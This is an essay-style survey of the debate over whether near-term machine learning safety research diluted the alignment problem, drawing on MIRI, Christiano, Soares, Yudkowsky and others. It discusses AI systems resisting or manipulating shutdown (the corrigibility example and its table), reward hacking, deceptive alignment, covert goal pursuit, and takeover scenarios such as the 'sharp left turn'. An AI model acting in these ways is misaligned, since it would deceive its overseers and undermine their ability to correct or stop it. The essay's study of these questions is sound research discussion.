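# Did near-term machine learning safety research dilute the alignment problem?

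## What alignment meant, and what near-term safety research proposed

The alignment problem is how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. The first people to work on it were thinking of systems more intelligent than any human, and they feared that such a system could kill everyone if given the wrong goal. From about 2016, much AI safety research turned to failures that researchers can produce and measure in existing machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples or rewards. Critics at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, later charged that this near-term safety research drew effort, meaning or urgency away from the alignment problem. This dilution charge rests on a view of what the problem was before 2016.

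### The problem as of 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known statement in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not care about people. He also argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so such a machine has reason to acquire resources and stop anyone from interfering. Bostrom called the task of avoiding this outcome the control problem. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 13* explains, he divided it into the old problem of a sponsor getting an employee to do what the sponsor wants and the new problem of a developer getting an AI to do what the developer wants.

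MIRI worked on the developer's difficulty. In December 2014, its paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divided this into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify goals that are good for people, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

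MIRI held that testing alone could never justify confidence in a superintelligent system. In its example, a 2002 experiment, a search algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that option, and a superintelligent system would find many more such options. MIRI wanted theory first, on the model of computer chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how an ideal player would search the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but the description explains what a practical chess program is approximating and why its shortcuts work.

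Agent foundations is MIRI's name for the attempt to do the same for intelligent agents in general. Its central topics were how an agent should model a world that contains it, what makes one available action better than another, how an agent should reason when it can't work out every logical consequence of what it knows, and how it should judge a successor more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that few others were working on and that ordinary AI research might not solve along the way. They thought program verification was crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already working on it.

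One small problem shows the style of the research. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent that accepts being shut down. Their agent chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility, utility being a number that scores outcomes. It acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores points for its ordinary task. If somebody does, it scores a fixed amount *h* for shutting down. The expected utility of a first action *a* is then

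P(not pressed | *a*) × (task value of *a*) + P(pressed | *a*) × *h*.

The agent's choice depends on the size of *h*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that doing the task without interfering is worth 10 and leaves a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can instead give up 1 to hinder the programmers, which cuts the chance to 10%, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90%.

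| Reward for shutting down (*h*) | Get on with the task | Hinder the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The agent does best by keeping people away from the button when *h* is low, and by getting them to press it when *h* is high, if necessary by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general form. Setting *h* equal to the best score available without a press removes both incentives in this simple case. But such an agent has no reason to maintain machinery that matters only during a shutdown, and the conditions also required that any new agent it builds obey the button. None of the utility functions they examined met all the conditions, and they left the problem "wide-open".

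The button stood for correction in general, and they had no plan to attach one to real machines. They noted that a simple program is easy to switch off. The difficulty begins only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or deceiving the people near it, and in 2015 nobody had such an agent to experiment on.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of machine learning systems. They named five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

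- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking, or getting a high score by a route that the designers did not want: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight, or training a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost something.
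- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use: habits that served in the office are dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two cases, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right, but evaluating it takes a lot of resources. In the last two, the objective is right, but the learning goes wrong.

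The vase example shows why even everyday cases are hard. A robot penalised for any change in its surroundings would also resist changes that other people make. One could instead compare the results of its actions with what would have happened if it had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly being passive. For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that a laboratory could run immediately, such as training a speech recogniser to detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent has made its transcription unreliable.

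Amodei and colleagues openly chose not to frame accidents around superintelligent agents, which public discussion had dwelt on. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016), announcing their paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described its five problems as long-term research questions that were "minor issues today". The paper placed MIRI's researchers in a "futurist community" that had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". Amodei and colleagues expected their own empirical approach to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

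Much of the later dispute depends on that expectation. They supported it with three trends: the growing promise of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. These trends are good reasons to think that the five problems will matter more as AI improves, but they don't show whether a remedy found on a weak system will still work on a strong one.

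### Two other programmes of 2016

MIRI was moving towards machine learning at the same time. In May it announced that half of its research team would spend most of the next year or more on a new agenda (MIRI, 2016). The agenda appeared in July as *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which set out eight topics on the assumption that advanced AI might develop fairly directly from current techniques. Three were about keeping people involved in a system's decisions, and five were about systems that act alone. Suppose a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and the cat nearby. Under one proposal, it would detect that its training had left unclear whether cats are food, and ask. Under another, it would have learned a cautious concept of food that excludes doubtful cases.

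The agenda set a stricter test than *Concrete Problems* did. A solution had to work for systems far more capable than any in existence. Taylor and colleagues considered a method unsatisfactory if it relied on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. Their example was a program that learns to play a video game by being rewarded for its score. A better learner may be worse at playing the game as intended, because it finds glitches that a weaker one misses.

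The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), compared the three agendas. By MIRI's account, agent foundations began with the least understood long-term problems, since those probably needed the most work. *Concrete Problems*, as MIRI described it, began with the long-term problems most relevant to present systems, since AI researchers could most easily connect those to existing work. A chart in the announcement matched four of the five concrete problems, all but safe exploration, with topics on MIRI's new list. One of the unmatched topics was "averting instrumental incentives", the problem of building systems that have no default incentive to deceive their operators or compete with them for resources. This topic includes the shutdown problem, which *Concrete Problems* did mention, in a parenthesis on side effects, as an interesting problem in its own right.

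The two lists overlapped a good deal but differed on the topic that the critics would later call lethal. Nobody treated this difference as a dispute in 2016. Taylor and three colleagues described both other agendas as valuable. One of those colleagues was Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who later became one of the field's most severe critics.

In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, proposed a different approach, which was to work on aligning "prosaic" AI. He used the term for AI as capable as humans and built from roughly existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the probability that people would build such AI above 10%. The danger he described was as grave as the one that concerned MIRI. He imagined an automated company, trained to maximise profit, that outcompetes human firms, manipulates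 governments and outgrows its shareholders' control, and he wrote that nobody had a ready-to-implement method for making such a system serve human wishes. But if future AI used existing methods, researchers could start work on alignment at once, because waiting would teach them little that they needed.

Some at MIRI believed that prosaic AI could not be aligned at all without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since one must rule out every possible approach, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if the problem was insoluble, strong evidence of this would be valuable because it might persuade AI developers to coordinate or change course. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he still expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did.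 MIRI's machine learning agenda was not prosaic alignment either. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained that it allowed for AI descended from current techniques but still assumed that aligning such AI would take new insight.

Prosaic alignment uses the methods of near-term safety research to pursue the same goal as MIRI, so an objection to studying present-day failures for their own sake does not automatically apply to it.

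### How the names changed

Yudkowsky's early term was "Friendly AI", which in 2001 meant the study of how to get beneficial and harmless actions from AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. MIRI still used the name in October 2014, when *New paper*, its notice of the shutdown paper, listed three of that paper's writers as the "Friendly AI research team". Bostrom's "control problem" was a competing term, but neither MIRI nor Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, liked it.

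In 2014 Russell wrote of a "value alignment problem" and urged the field to build intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. Extinction was one of his concerns, but never the only one. In an answer on the website Edge, he wrote that there was a "much more immediate reason" for the research, which was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. His example was a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers what the owner likes.

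Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested the term "the alignment problem" to MIRI in conversation that year, and that both began using it before discovering that they meant different things. Russell meant giving an AI good goals that defer to people. MIRI meant getting good outcomes from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, including limits on what the system could do. Nate Soares of MIRI skimmed this account and said it did not quite match his memory, so the details are uncertain. MIRI's documents do show a change in how it used the word. Its agenda of December 2014 was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it after agent foundations in July 2016, when "aligned" in the new agenda meant aligned with the interests of a system's operators.

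The term "AI safety" was even looser. Amodei and colleagues noted that people often used it to mean reducing accident risk in general, which covers an office robot as well as a superintelligence.

Christiano switched from the term "control" to "alignment" in 2017. In April 2018 he published a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compared such an AI to a willing human assistant, who may misunderstand an instruction or buy the wrong fruit and still be aligned. The definition excludes errors of knowledge and skill, as well as locking a hostile system in a secure box. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these discussions, objected that it also excluded urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano replied that nearly all of MIRI's work fit the narrow definition.

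Christiano reserved "the alignment problem" for powerful systems, but once even a modest program could understand a request, one could ask whether it was "aligned." The word "alignment" had at least three original meanings, so anyone who claims it was later diluted has to specify which one they mean. Russell's meaning included household robots from the start.

### From 2015 to 2022

- January 2015: Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).
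- Summer 2016: Russell received more than $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute listed value alignment among its primary objectives.
- November 2017: *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the concrete problems into small test environments for learning programs. Two standard algorithms learned to maximise the reward they could see and failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted, as the researchers had expected of methods with no mechanism for the difference.
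- 2017 to 2021: Christiano joined OpenAI after a doctorate and came to run its language model alignment team, so that "alignment" now named work on existing systems inside an AI company. By the time of an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center.
- 2021 and 2022: critics at and around MIRI published the essays that state the dilution charge most fully.

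## The charge set out as an argument

The critics made their charge in parts and never wrote it out as a single argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated some parts in an online chat in September 2021 and in a June 2022 essay. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, his colleagues at MIRI, added others in July 2022. The critics complained about different things, so a reply to one complaint may not answer another.

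### What Yudkowsky and Soares wrote

In the chat, Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous. One asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community, and he answered, "Very grim." He said that almost everyone was failing to engage with the hard problems. Their work would predictably be useless for a superintelligent system, and it taught him nothing he couldn't have said before the paper appeared. He blamed people's preference for projects that they know will succeed and lead to a publication, which he said rules out real research from the start.

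Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He thought Paul Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though he considered them all wrong. In his view, Chris Olah's attempts to understand the insides of neural networks were on a path to something important, but moving too slowly. Christiano and Olah had both co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Yudkowsky was not dismissing everyone who worked on machine learning.

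A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he valued decades of small steps as much as the guest did. He suspected they disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. He expected a lethal system to arrive while the field still had nothing but papers about small problems. His complaint therefore rests partly on a forecast, since the same papers might be a sensible start for a field with fifty years to work.

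*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would kill everyone. The last seven concern the people working on the alignment problem. Yudkowsky writes that young scientists usually start out too hopeful and learn from failure, but that the first big failure with AGI would leave nobody alive to learn.

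Yudkowsky made the charge in item 38, where he wrote that the field of AI safety was getting nowhere with "its enormous lethal problems". He argued that those problems were out of reach, so the field had filled up with people who were willing to work in it anyway. Almost all of them had come to tackle problems "on which they can appear to succeed". As long as that brought them papers and funding, they had little reason to try something harder and fail. He added that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, and that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise, which would drown out the little progress that others were making.

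MIRI later published a revised version of the essay, last updated in May 2025. It drops most of the last seven items but keeps item 38 almost word for word. The one softening is that researchers are now "likely to" fail at the harder project. The revision also gives a further reason for the neglect, which is that commercial incentives don't force anyone to solve the lethal problems. Those problems don't appear in the same form when people are trying to make today's products work or to stop robotic cars from running anyone over.

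Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, went through about a dozen approaches, mostly as imaginary conversations with their supporters. For each one, he asked essentially whether it would still work after the "sharp left turn", his name for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely and its alignment does not. He warned that he had probably misrepresented some of the approaches, and he praised everyone involved for trying.

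One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answered that nobody knew how to keep a highly capable system pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is harder to specify than diamond because it involves what the listener believes and what counts as manipulation. He thought the proposal depended on having already solved the hard part.

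In a footnote, Soares counted about three approaches with MIRI's support that attacked part of the central problem, and one or two others that might. He counted two more that could give small safety gains, and nine or more that seemed to him to assume the problem away or try to avoid it. He concluded that most of the field, measured by hours of work, was not trying to solve the problem he expected to kill everyone. He compared it to a pandemic preparedness field that ignores the worst outbreaks and encourages people to eat healthily. Unlike Yudkowsky, he called the problem "normally hard", and he feared "death by problem not assailed".

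This count shows how neglected Soares thought the central problem was, but it can't show that near-term safety research caused the neglect. The nine include political agreements between AI companies, dividing AI into narrow services, and "superbabies", none of which is a study of failures in existing systems. Soares's description of newcomers to the field is more relevant to the charge. He wrote that one group studies "some local phenomenon of modern systems" that has little to do with the difficulties he expects later, and calls this alignment. He exempted interpretability from this criticism.

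### Three complaints

Bensinger stated the case against near-term research most directly, in a reply to a single plan that Soares reproduced. The plan came from Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier worked on the shutdown problem, and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. They wanted to offer companies alignment methods for limited AI systems and improve the methods over time. They started with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories.

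A classifier meant to detect a collapsed lung may learn to detect the chest drain that doctors insert afterwards, because the drain is easier to see. In Armstrong's simplified test, a program learns from pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written on the picture. It is then shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. The program should detect that two different rules fit its training data and ask a person which is right. The cooking robot example in MIRI's 2016 agenda used much the same idea, though MIRI wanted solutions that would also work for far more capable systems.

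Bensinger expected little overlap between making a classifier cautious and making an AGI safe. He compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. His reply contains all three complaints that make up the dilution charge.

**Effort was diverted.** Bensinger wrote that "redirecting resources" from AGI to classifiers seemed wasteful. Soares came close to this when he wrote that most researchers were wandering off in other directions, though he mainly wanted more people to attack the central problem. Yudkowsky mostly blamed a taste for publishable work, and he thought the lethal problems were beyond the people in the field. If so, moving them to those problems would have achieved little.

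**The word "alignment" was watered down.** Soares used this phrase about people who study the quirks of present systems. Bensinger agreed that the broader use could distract from the core difficulties, but marked this as less important. Yudkowsky has complained about the word elsewhere, but item 38 doesn't depend on that complaint.

**Easy successes gave a false sense of progress.** Bensinger didn't want the field to conclude that its classifiers and Go programs were aligned and the problem was nearly solved. Soares had a similar worry about language models. He wrote that training one to answer moral questions is as easy as training one to explain jokes, and that people took this as a sign that alignment was easy. But his theory had never predicted that moral questions would be especially hard for a language model, so success with them was no evidence against it. Yudkowsky also remarked that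 the field couldn't recognise real progress.

Armstrong and Gorman responded to the first complaint. Gorman accepted that aligning AGI was more than a larger version of making narrow systems robust, but said that researchers had to scale the problem down to something they could start on. Armstrong said that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful but had run their course, perhaps temporarily, and that experiments would lead to new theory. On his account, he turned to classifiers because theory had stalled. This motive differs from the one Yudkowsky described, though it doesn't show that the classifiers would help.

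### Four premises

None of the critics set out the argument in numbered steps, so the version below is a reconstruction. It is meant to make the complaint about diverted effort as strong as their texts allow.

1. The lethal problem differs in kind from the failures of weak AI systems, and it barely shows itself in them.
2. Near-term safety research does not touch the lethal problem.
3. The field rewards tractable work, so researchers choose problems on which they can show success.
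4. The researchers and money could otherwise have gone to the lethal problem, and would have done some good there.

If all four are true, near-term safety research took useful effort away from the alignment problem.

The critics held that the problem differs in kind. Bensinger wrote that the difficulty of aligning AGI came mostly from "qualitatively new risks". Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned and deceive its programmers. He expected this of a superintelligence but not of a safely weak system.

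It doesn't follow that work on weak systems is useless. Researchers might use them to develop tools that also work on strong systems, or provoke a dangerous behaviour early to study it. The critics therefore need a separate premise, that near-term research doesn't address the lethal problem. Yudkowsky asserted this in the chat and Bensinger asserted it about classifiers, but Soares exempted interpretability, so he didn't apply it to all work on existing systems.

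The premise about rewards is Yudkowsky's main theme, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later offered his own model of how such selection works. The premise explains why the diversion happened but isn't needed to show that it did. Researchers might have chosen near-term problems because they honestly believed these were the best route to solving the lethal one, and the harm would have been the same if they were wrong.

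The critics gave the least support for the claim that the effort could have gone elsewhere. In the 2021 chat, a guest asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign researchers if he were dictator, and his first thought was "I don't know". He later wondered what others were supposed to do about alignment research when he wasn't sure what to try himself. *AGI Ruin* describes a better world in which half the people going into string theory had worked on alignment instead, but those people would have come from physics, not from near-term safety research. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could get great alignment work by paying successful scientists from other fields $5 million each.

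Soares was more hopeful. He guessed that the few theoretical programmes he favoured would take a century at their current pace, but that fifty people instead of three to six might succeed. He also said that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost every researcher he knew of whose work would help with the central problem if it succeeded. This suggests that people with suitable ideas were scarcer than money. Showing that near-term research held back work on the central problem would therefore require finding researchers who could have done that harder work but were drawn away from it.

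The three complaints don't all depend on the same premises. In the table, a complaint "stands" if it would not be refuted were the given premise false, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

| If this premise is false | Effort was diverted | The word was watered down | Progress looked greater than it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lethal problem barely shows itself in weak systems | Stands only if researchers studied the wrong failures | Mostly falls | Stands if remedies fail on stronger systems |
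| Near-term research does not touch the lethal problem | Becomes a question of how much it helps | Stands | Stands in part |
| The field rewards tractable work | Stands, with a different explanation | Stands | Stands |
| The effort could have gone to the lethal problem | Falls | Stands | Stands |

The last row separates the complaints most sharply. If everyone in near-term safety research would otherwise have built ordinary commercial software, the research took nobody away from the lethal problem, but governments, companies or other researchers could still have concluded from its successes that the problem was under control.

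The argument also depends on the lethal problem being serious enough to deserve the effort, but not on Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophic goals by default. He still finds this outcome plausible enough to justify a large effort to prevent it. Someone with that view could accept all four premises.

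### How far other researchers agreed

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), published two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, listed 19 points of agreement. In the fourth, Christiano wrote that many projects intended to help with alignment "don't make progress on key difficulties" and would not much reduce the risk of catastrophe. He linked this to people's tendency to take up the most tractable research without being too picky about what it helps with, and to low concern for the long-term future. He thought relatively few researchers were working effectively on the technical problems that mattered most for human survival.

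Other points on his list help explain why this might happen. When people think about accidents, they think of risks that seem realistic and less like science fiction, and these are much less likely to be existential. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. And while researchers in other fields often choose problems because they are tractable or only just out of reach, people chose alignment because it was important, so nobody has made sure it is soluble.

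Christiano thus accepted the premise about rewards and agreed that the important problems were neglected. Because he co-authored *Concrete Problems*, his agreement is better evidence than another complaint from MIRI would be. But he named no projects and didn't say their researchers would have done better work elsewhere.

Christiano also rejected much of the rest. He wrote that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from experiments beforehand. Christiano accepted the first claim but not the second. He thought the lack of outside pressure to solve the problem made it vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. He also objected that Yudkowsky treated the failure of one version of a technique as a reason to give up on the whole line of research, when later researchers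 might find a version that worked.

Christiano made a related objection in a comment on Soares's essay. He wrote that Soares relied on a rough intuition about which part of alignment was hard, and that this intuition had little contact with experiment or formal reasoning. Christiano doubted that it was precise enough for deciding what others should work on.

Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, listed specific ways an AI might become capable far beyond its training, such as longer chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error after release. It then checked whether a proposed alignment method would still work in each case, and added any gap to a list of problems. Soares had placed the group's main project among the nine or more approaches that he said avoided the central problem, but Christiano thought it addressed the difficulties that anyone could state concretely.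 The critics' estimate of how much work missed the lethal problem therefore depends heavily on who classifies the work.

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022), eight members of the team anonymously rated and commented on the items in Yudkowsky's list. They summarised item 38 as a claim that the field was not productive on the lethal problems and that incentives favoured easier successes. It was among the items they disagreed about most. Two of them said they couldn't evaluate the claim because it depended on the boundaries of the field.

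That is a substantial objection. The claim that most of the field ignores extinction is easy to support if "AI safety" includes everyone who uses the label for work on self-driving cars or image classifiers, but much harder to establish if it includes only people who are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky didn't say which he meant. The survey can't settle the matter, since its respondents were eight employees of one company judging a charge against their own profession. Its organiser, Victoria Krakovna, later thought that the team's views had probably stayed about the same or moved further from Yudkowsky's, but she had not repeated the survey.

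In April 2026, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compared the list with four years of AI development and judged that Christiano's predictions had held up better than Yudkowsky's. It did not assess the items about the safety community because its author was not a member of the field.

The same disagreement soon came up again in the comments. One reader argued that automated research had already produced stronger published results in AI safety than in AI capabilities, and cited a system that discovers ways to attack language models. The reply was that such results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligent system. After four more years of research, there was still no agreed way to tell which work counts toward that goal.

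### Was the word watered down?

Bensinger wrote in 2022 that "alignment" was then a word for "the AGI problem in particular". In an online exchange, Christiano denied the stronger claim that it once meant preventing AI from killing everyone. The early definitions by Russell and MIRI, and his own, are all broader than survival. Christiano especially criticized Yudkowsky's habit of using the word for whatever research is needed for advanced AI to turn out well. Under such a definition, people can't say what counts as alignment until they have settled which problems matter, so they end up arguing about the word. He thought the community had defined its terms badly and that no outsider had corrupted them.

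The person he was answering conceded that alignment had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that discussions of it on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, had usually been about that risk. The two claims are compatible, because a word can have a broad definition and still be used mostly by people with one particular danger in mind.

David Krueger, an AI researcher who works on existential risk, describes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* what happened when other people took up the word "alignment". He says people introduced it to name the hard technical problem of making an AI that shares its user's aims so well that the user can safely delegate to it. Most AI researchers ignored this problem or thought it silly until the language model GPT-3 arrived in 2020.

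GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and didn't follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruits with their translations and leave the last one blank. The model could already translate, and alignment techniques trained it to respond to a plain request. Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger says the word had previously meant getting them to *want* to do it.

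Christiano makes nearly the same distinction. Teaching GPT to understand an instruction improves its capability, while training it to comply with an instruction that it understands but doesn't follow is alignment. By this test, only some of the work on language models was alignment in a sense that Christiano had defined before GPT-3 existed.

Krueger's main concern is that confusion over what "alignment" means makes the situation look better than it is. When a company calls a model "aligned", it may mean only that the model seems well behaved. Verifying this is a separate problem, which he calls assurance and considers unsolved. The word also blurs the difference between a tool that follows an instruction and an agent whose values are good enough for people to hand over control. And it can suggest that present methods will work on superintelligent systems.

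He blames researchers concerned with extinction as well as those who study present-day models. The first group, he writes, often talks as if solving alignment would be enough for AI to go well. Yet an AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares about profit and not about people. He also thinks this group adopted the broad term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy by grouping existential risk with problems such as self-driving car crashes. If so, it caused part of the dilution itself.

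The complaint about the word is mostly wrong as history, because "alignment" never had a single meaning limited to lethal systems. A weaker version is true. The critics' own circle usually used the word for very capable AI, and after GPT-3 many more people applied it to the behaviour of current products. This makes it easy to mistake a report about a chatbot for news about superintelligence. But Soares and Krueger named no laboratory, funder or government that had made a worse decision because of this ambiguity, so the extent of any practical harm remains unknown.

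## Whether the lethal problem shows itself in weaker systems

The first premise of the dilution charge is that the lethal problem barely appears in weak AI systems. Everyone in the dispute accepts that weak systems misbehave. They disagree about how much researchers can learn about a system strong enough to kill everyone by studying that misbehaviour and the remedies that work on it.

### The sharp left turn

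Soares explained the sharp left turn most fully in an essay published shortly before his review of other people's plans. He set out his position in three steps, and said he was summarising it more than arguing for it.

1. Developers train an AI until its abilities generalise far beyond its training. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without special training in its most dangerous skills.
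2. Its good behaviour does not generalise with its abilities. Training had given it habits that suited the training situations, and those habits turn out to be shallow.
3. The new abilities then work against the old habits. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, so a capable planner has a reason to get round a habit of accepting shutdown.

Soares's analogy for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. It produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment those urges served fitness well enough. Their human descendants became intelligent enough to understand fitness and could have pursued it deliberately, but instead they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.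 They also reached the Moon, although selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering. Human abilities kept working in new environments, while human desires largely stopped tracking genetic fitness.

Soares thinks this happens because good thinking is much the same whatever it is for. In his view, a system learns the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans from many different tasks, just as people learn the same arithmetic from different counting problems. He thinks this draws systems towards good reasoning, but he sees nothing similar that would draw them towards their developers' goals, since a system can use accurate beliefs to pursue any goal.

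Yudkowsky makes the same point in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*. In the version MIRI maintains, he writes that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. If a system misjudges where a ball will land, it gets a worse score and training corrects the error. But a system that has the wrong goal and still behaves well in every training case gets the best possible score, so training does not correct the goal. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment once capabilities start to generalise far.

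Soares illustrated the danger with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining the landscape in *Minecraft*, and answers moral questions correctly. The staff decide that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it no longer accepts shutdown.

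Good test results before the turn therefore don't rule out disaster after it, which makes the theory hard to check. Soares admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected had already arrived, so people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late. He said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognise them. Critics have often complained that the theory is hard to check, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their response to Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

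### Problems that might appear late or all at once

In item 13 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that many problems will not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers, which it cannot do until it understands that it has programmers and knows what they want to see. Lacking better information, he guesses that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which problems appear, which would mean that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear after it.

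Researchers could try to produce such problems early, as some later did with models they deliberately misaligned. Yudkowsky wrote that this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, produced them, and found solutions that also worked on the real versions. He doubted they could do all three.

In item 14, Yudkowsky argues that an AI cannot seriously consider killing its programmers and taking over until it really has that option, which depends more on its situation than on its skill. Researchers can simulate that choice for a weaker system and train it to choose well. He expects this training to produce local fixes that would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence, because its thoughts would be very different.

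In item 15, Yudkowsky adds that a rapid gain in ability could set off many of these problems at about the same time. He again cites human history. By his rough dating, modern humans rose over 50,000 years and began farming 40,000 years in, and even farming did not break the link between their behaviour and genetic fitness. Contraception did, but it came later, in a short burst of new technology. If he is right, someone checking on humans every thousand years would have seen little cause for alarm until near the end.

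Christiano thought item 13 was misleading or wrong. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes lethal. If they fail to solve it, they die whether or not other problems would have followed. If they solve it, they can then study the later problems. Later problems therefore do little to change the overall odds. This is a good answer if problems arrive one after another, but a weaker one if item 15 is right and they arrive together.

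Something close to Yudkowsky's example has since appeared in existing AI systems. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that he and his colleagues had found some tendency in AI systems to pursue goals covertly. So an early form of at least one problem that Yudkowsky considers lethal is visible in weak systems, which supports Christiano's view that researchers can study deception before it becomes lethal. The finding is also compatible with item 13, where Yudkowsky allows for deception to appear before superintelligence and predicts that many other problems will come later.

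### Natural selection, breeding and childhood

Yudkowsky relies heavily on the example of evolution because he considers it the only known case in which a blind process of trial and selection produced general intelligence. Several critics have argued that evolution is not the closest analogy to AI training.

Christiano preferred to compare AI training with animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He tentatively concluded that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might hold up until far beyond present human abilities. The comparison assumes that the breeders can tell friendly people from people who are good at passing tests of friendliness.

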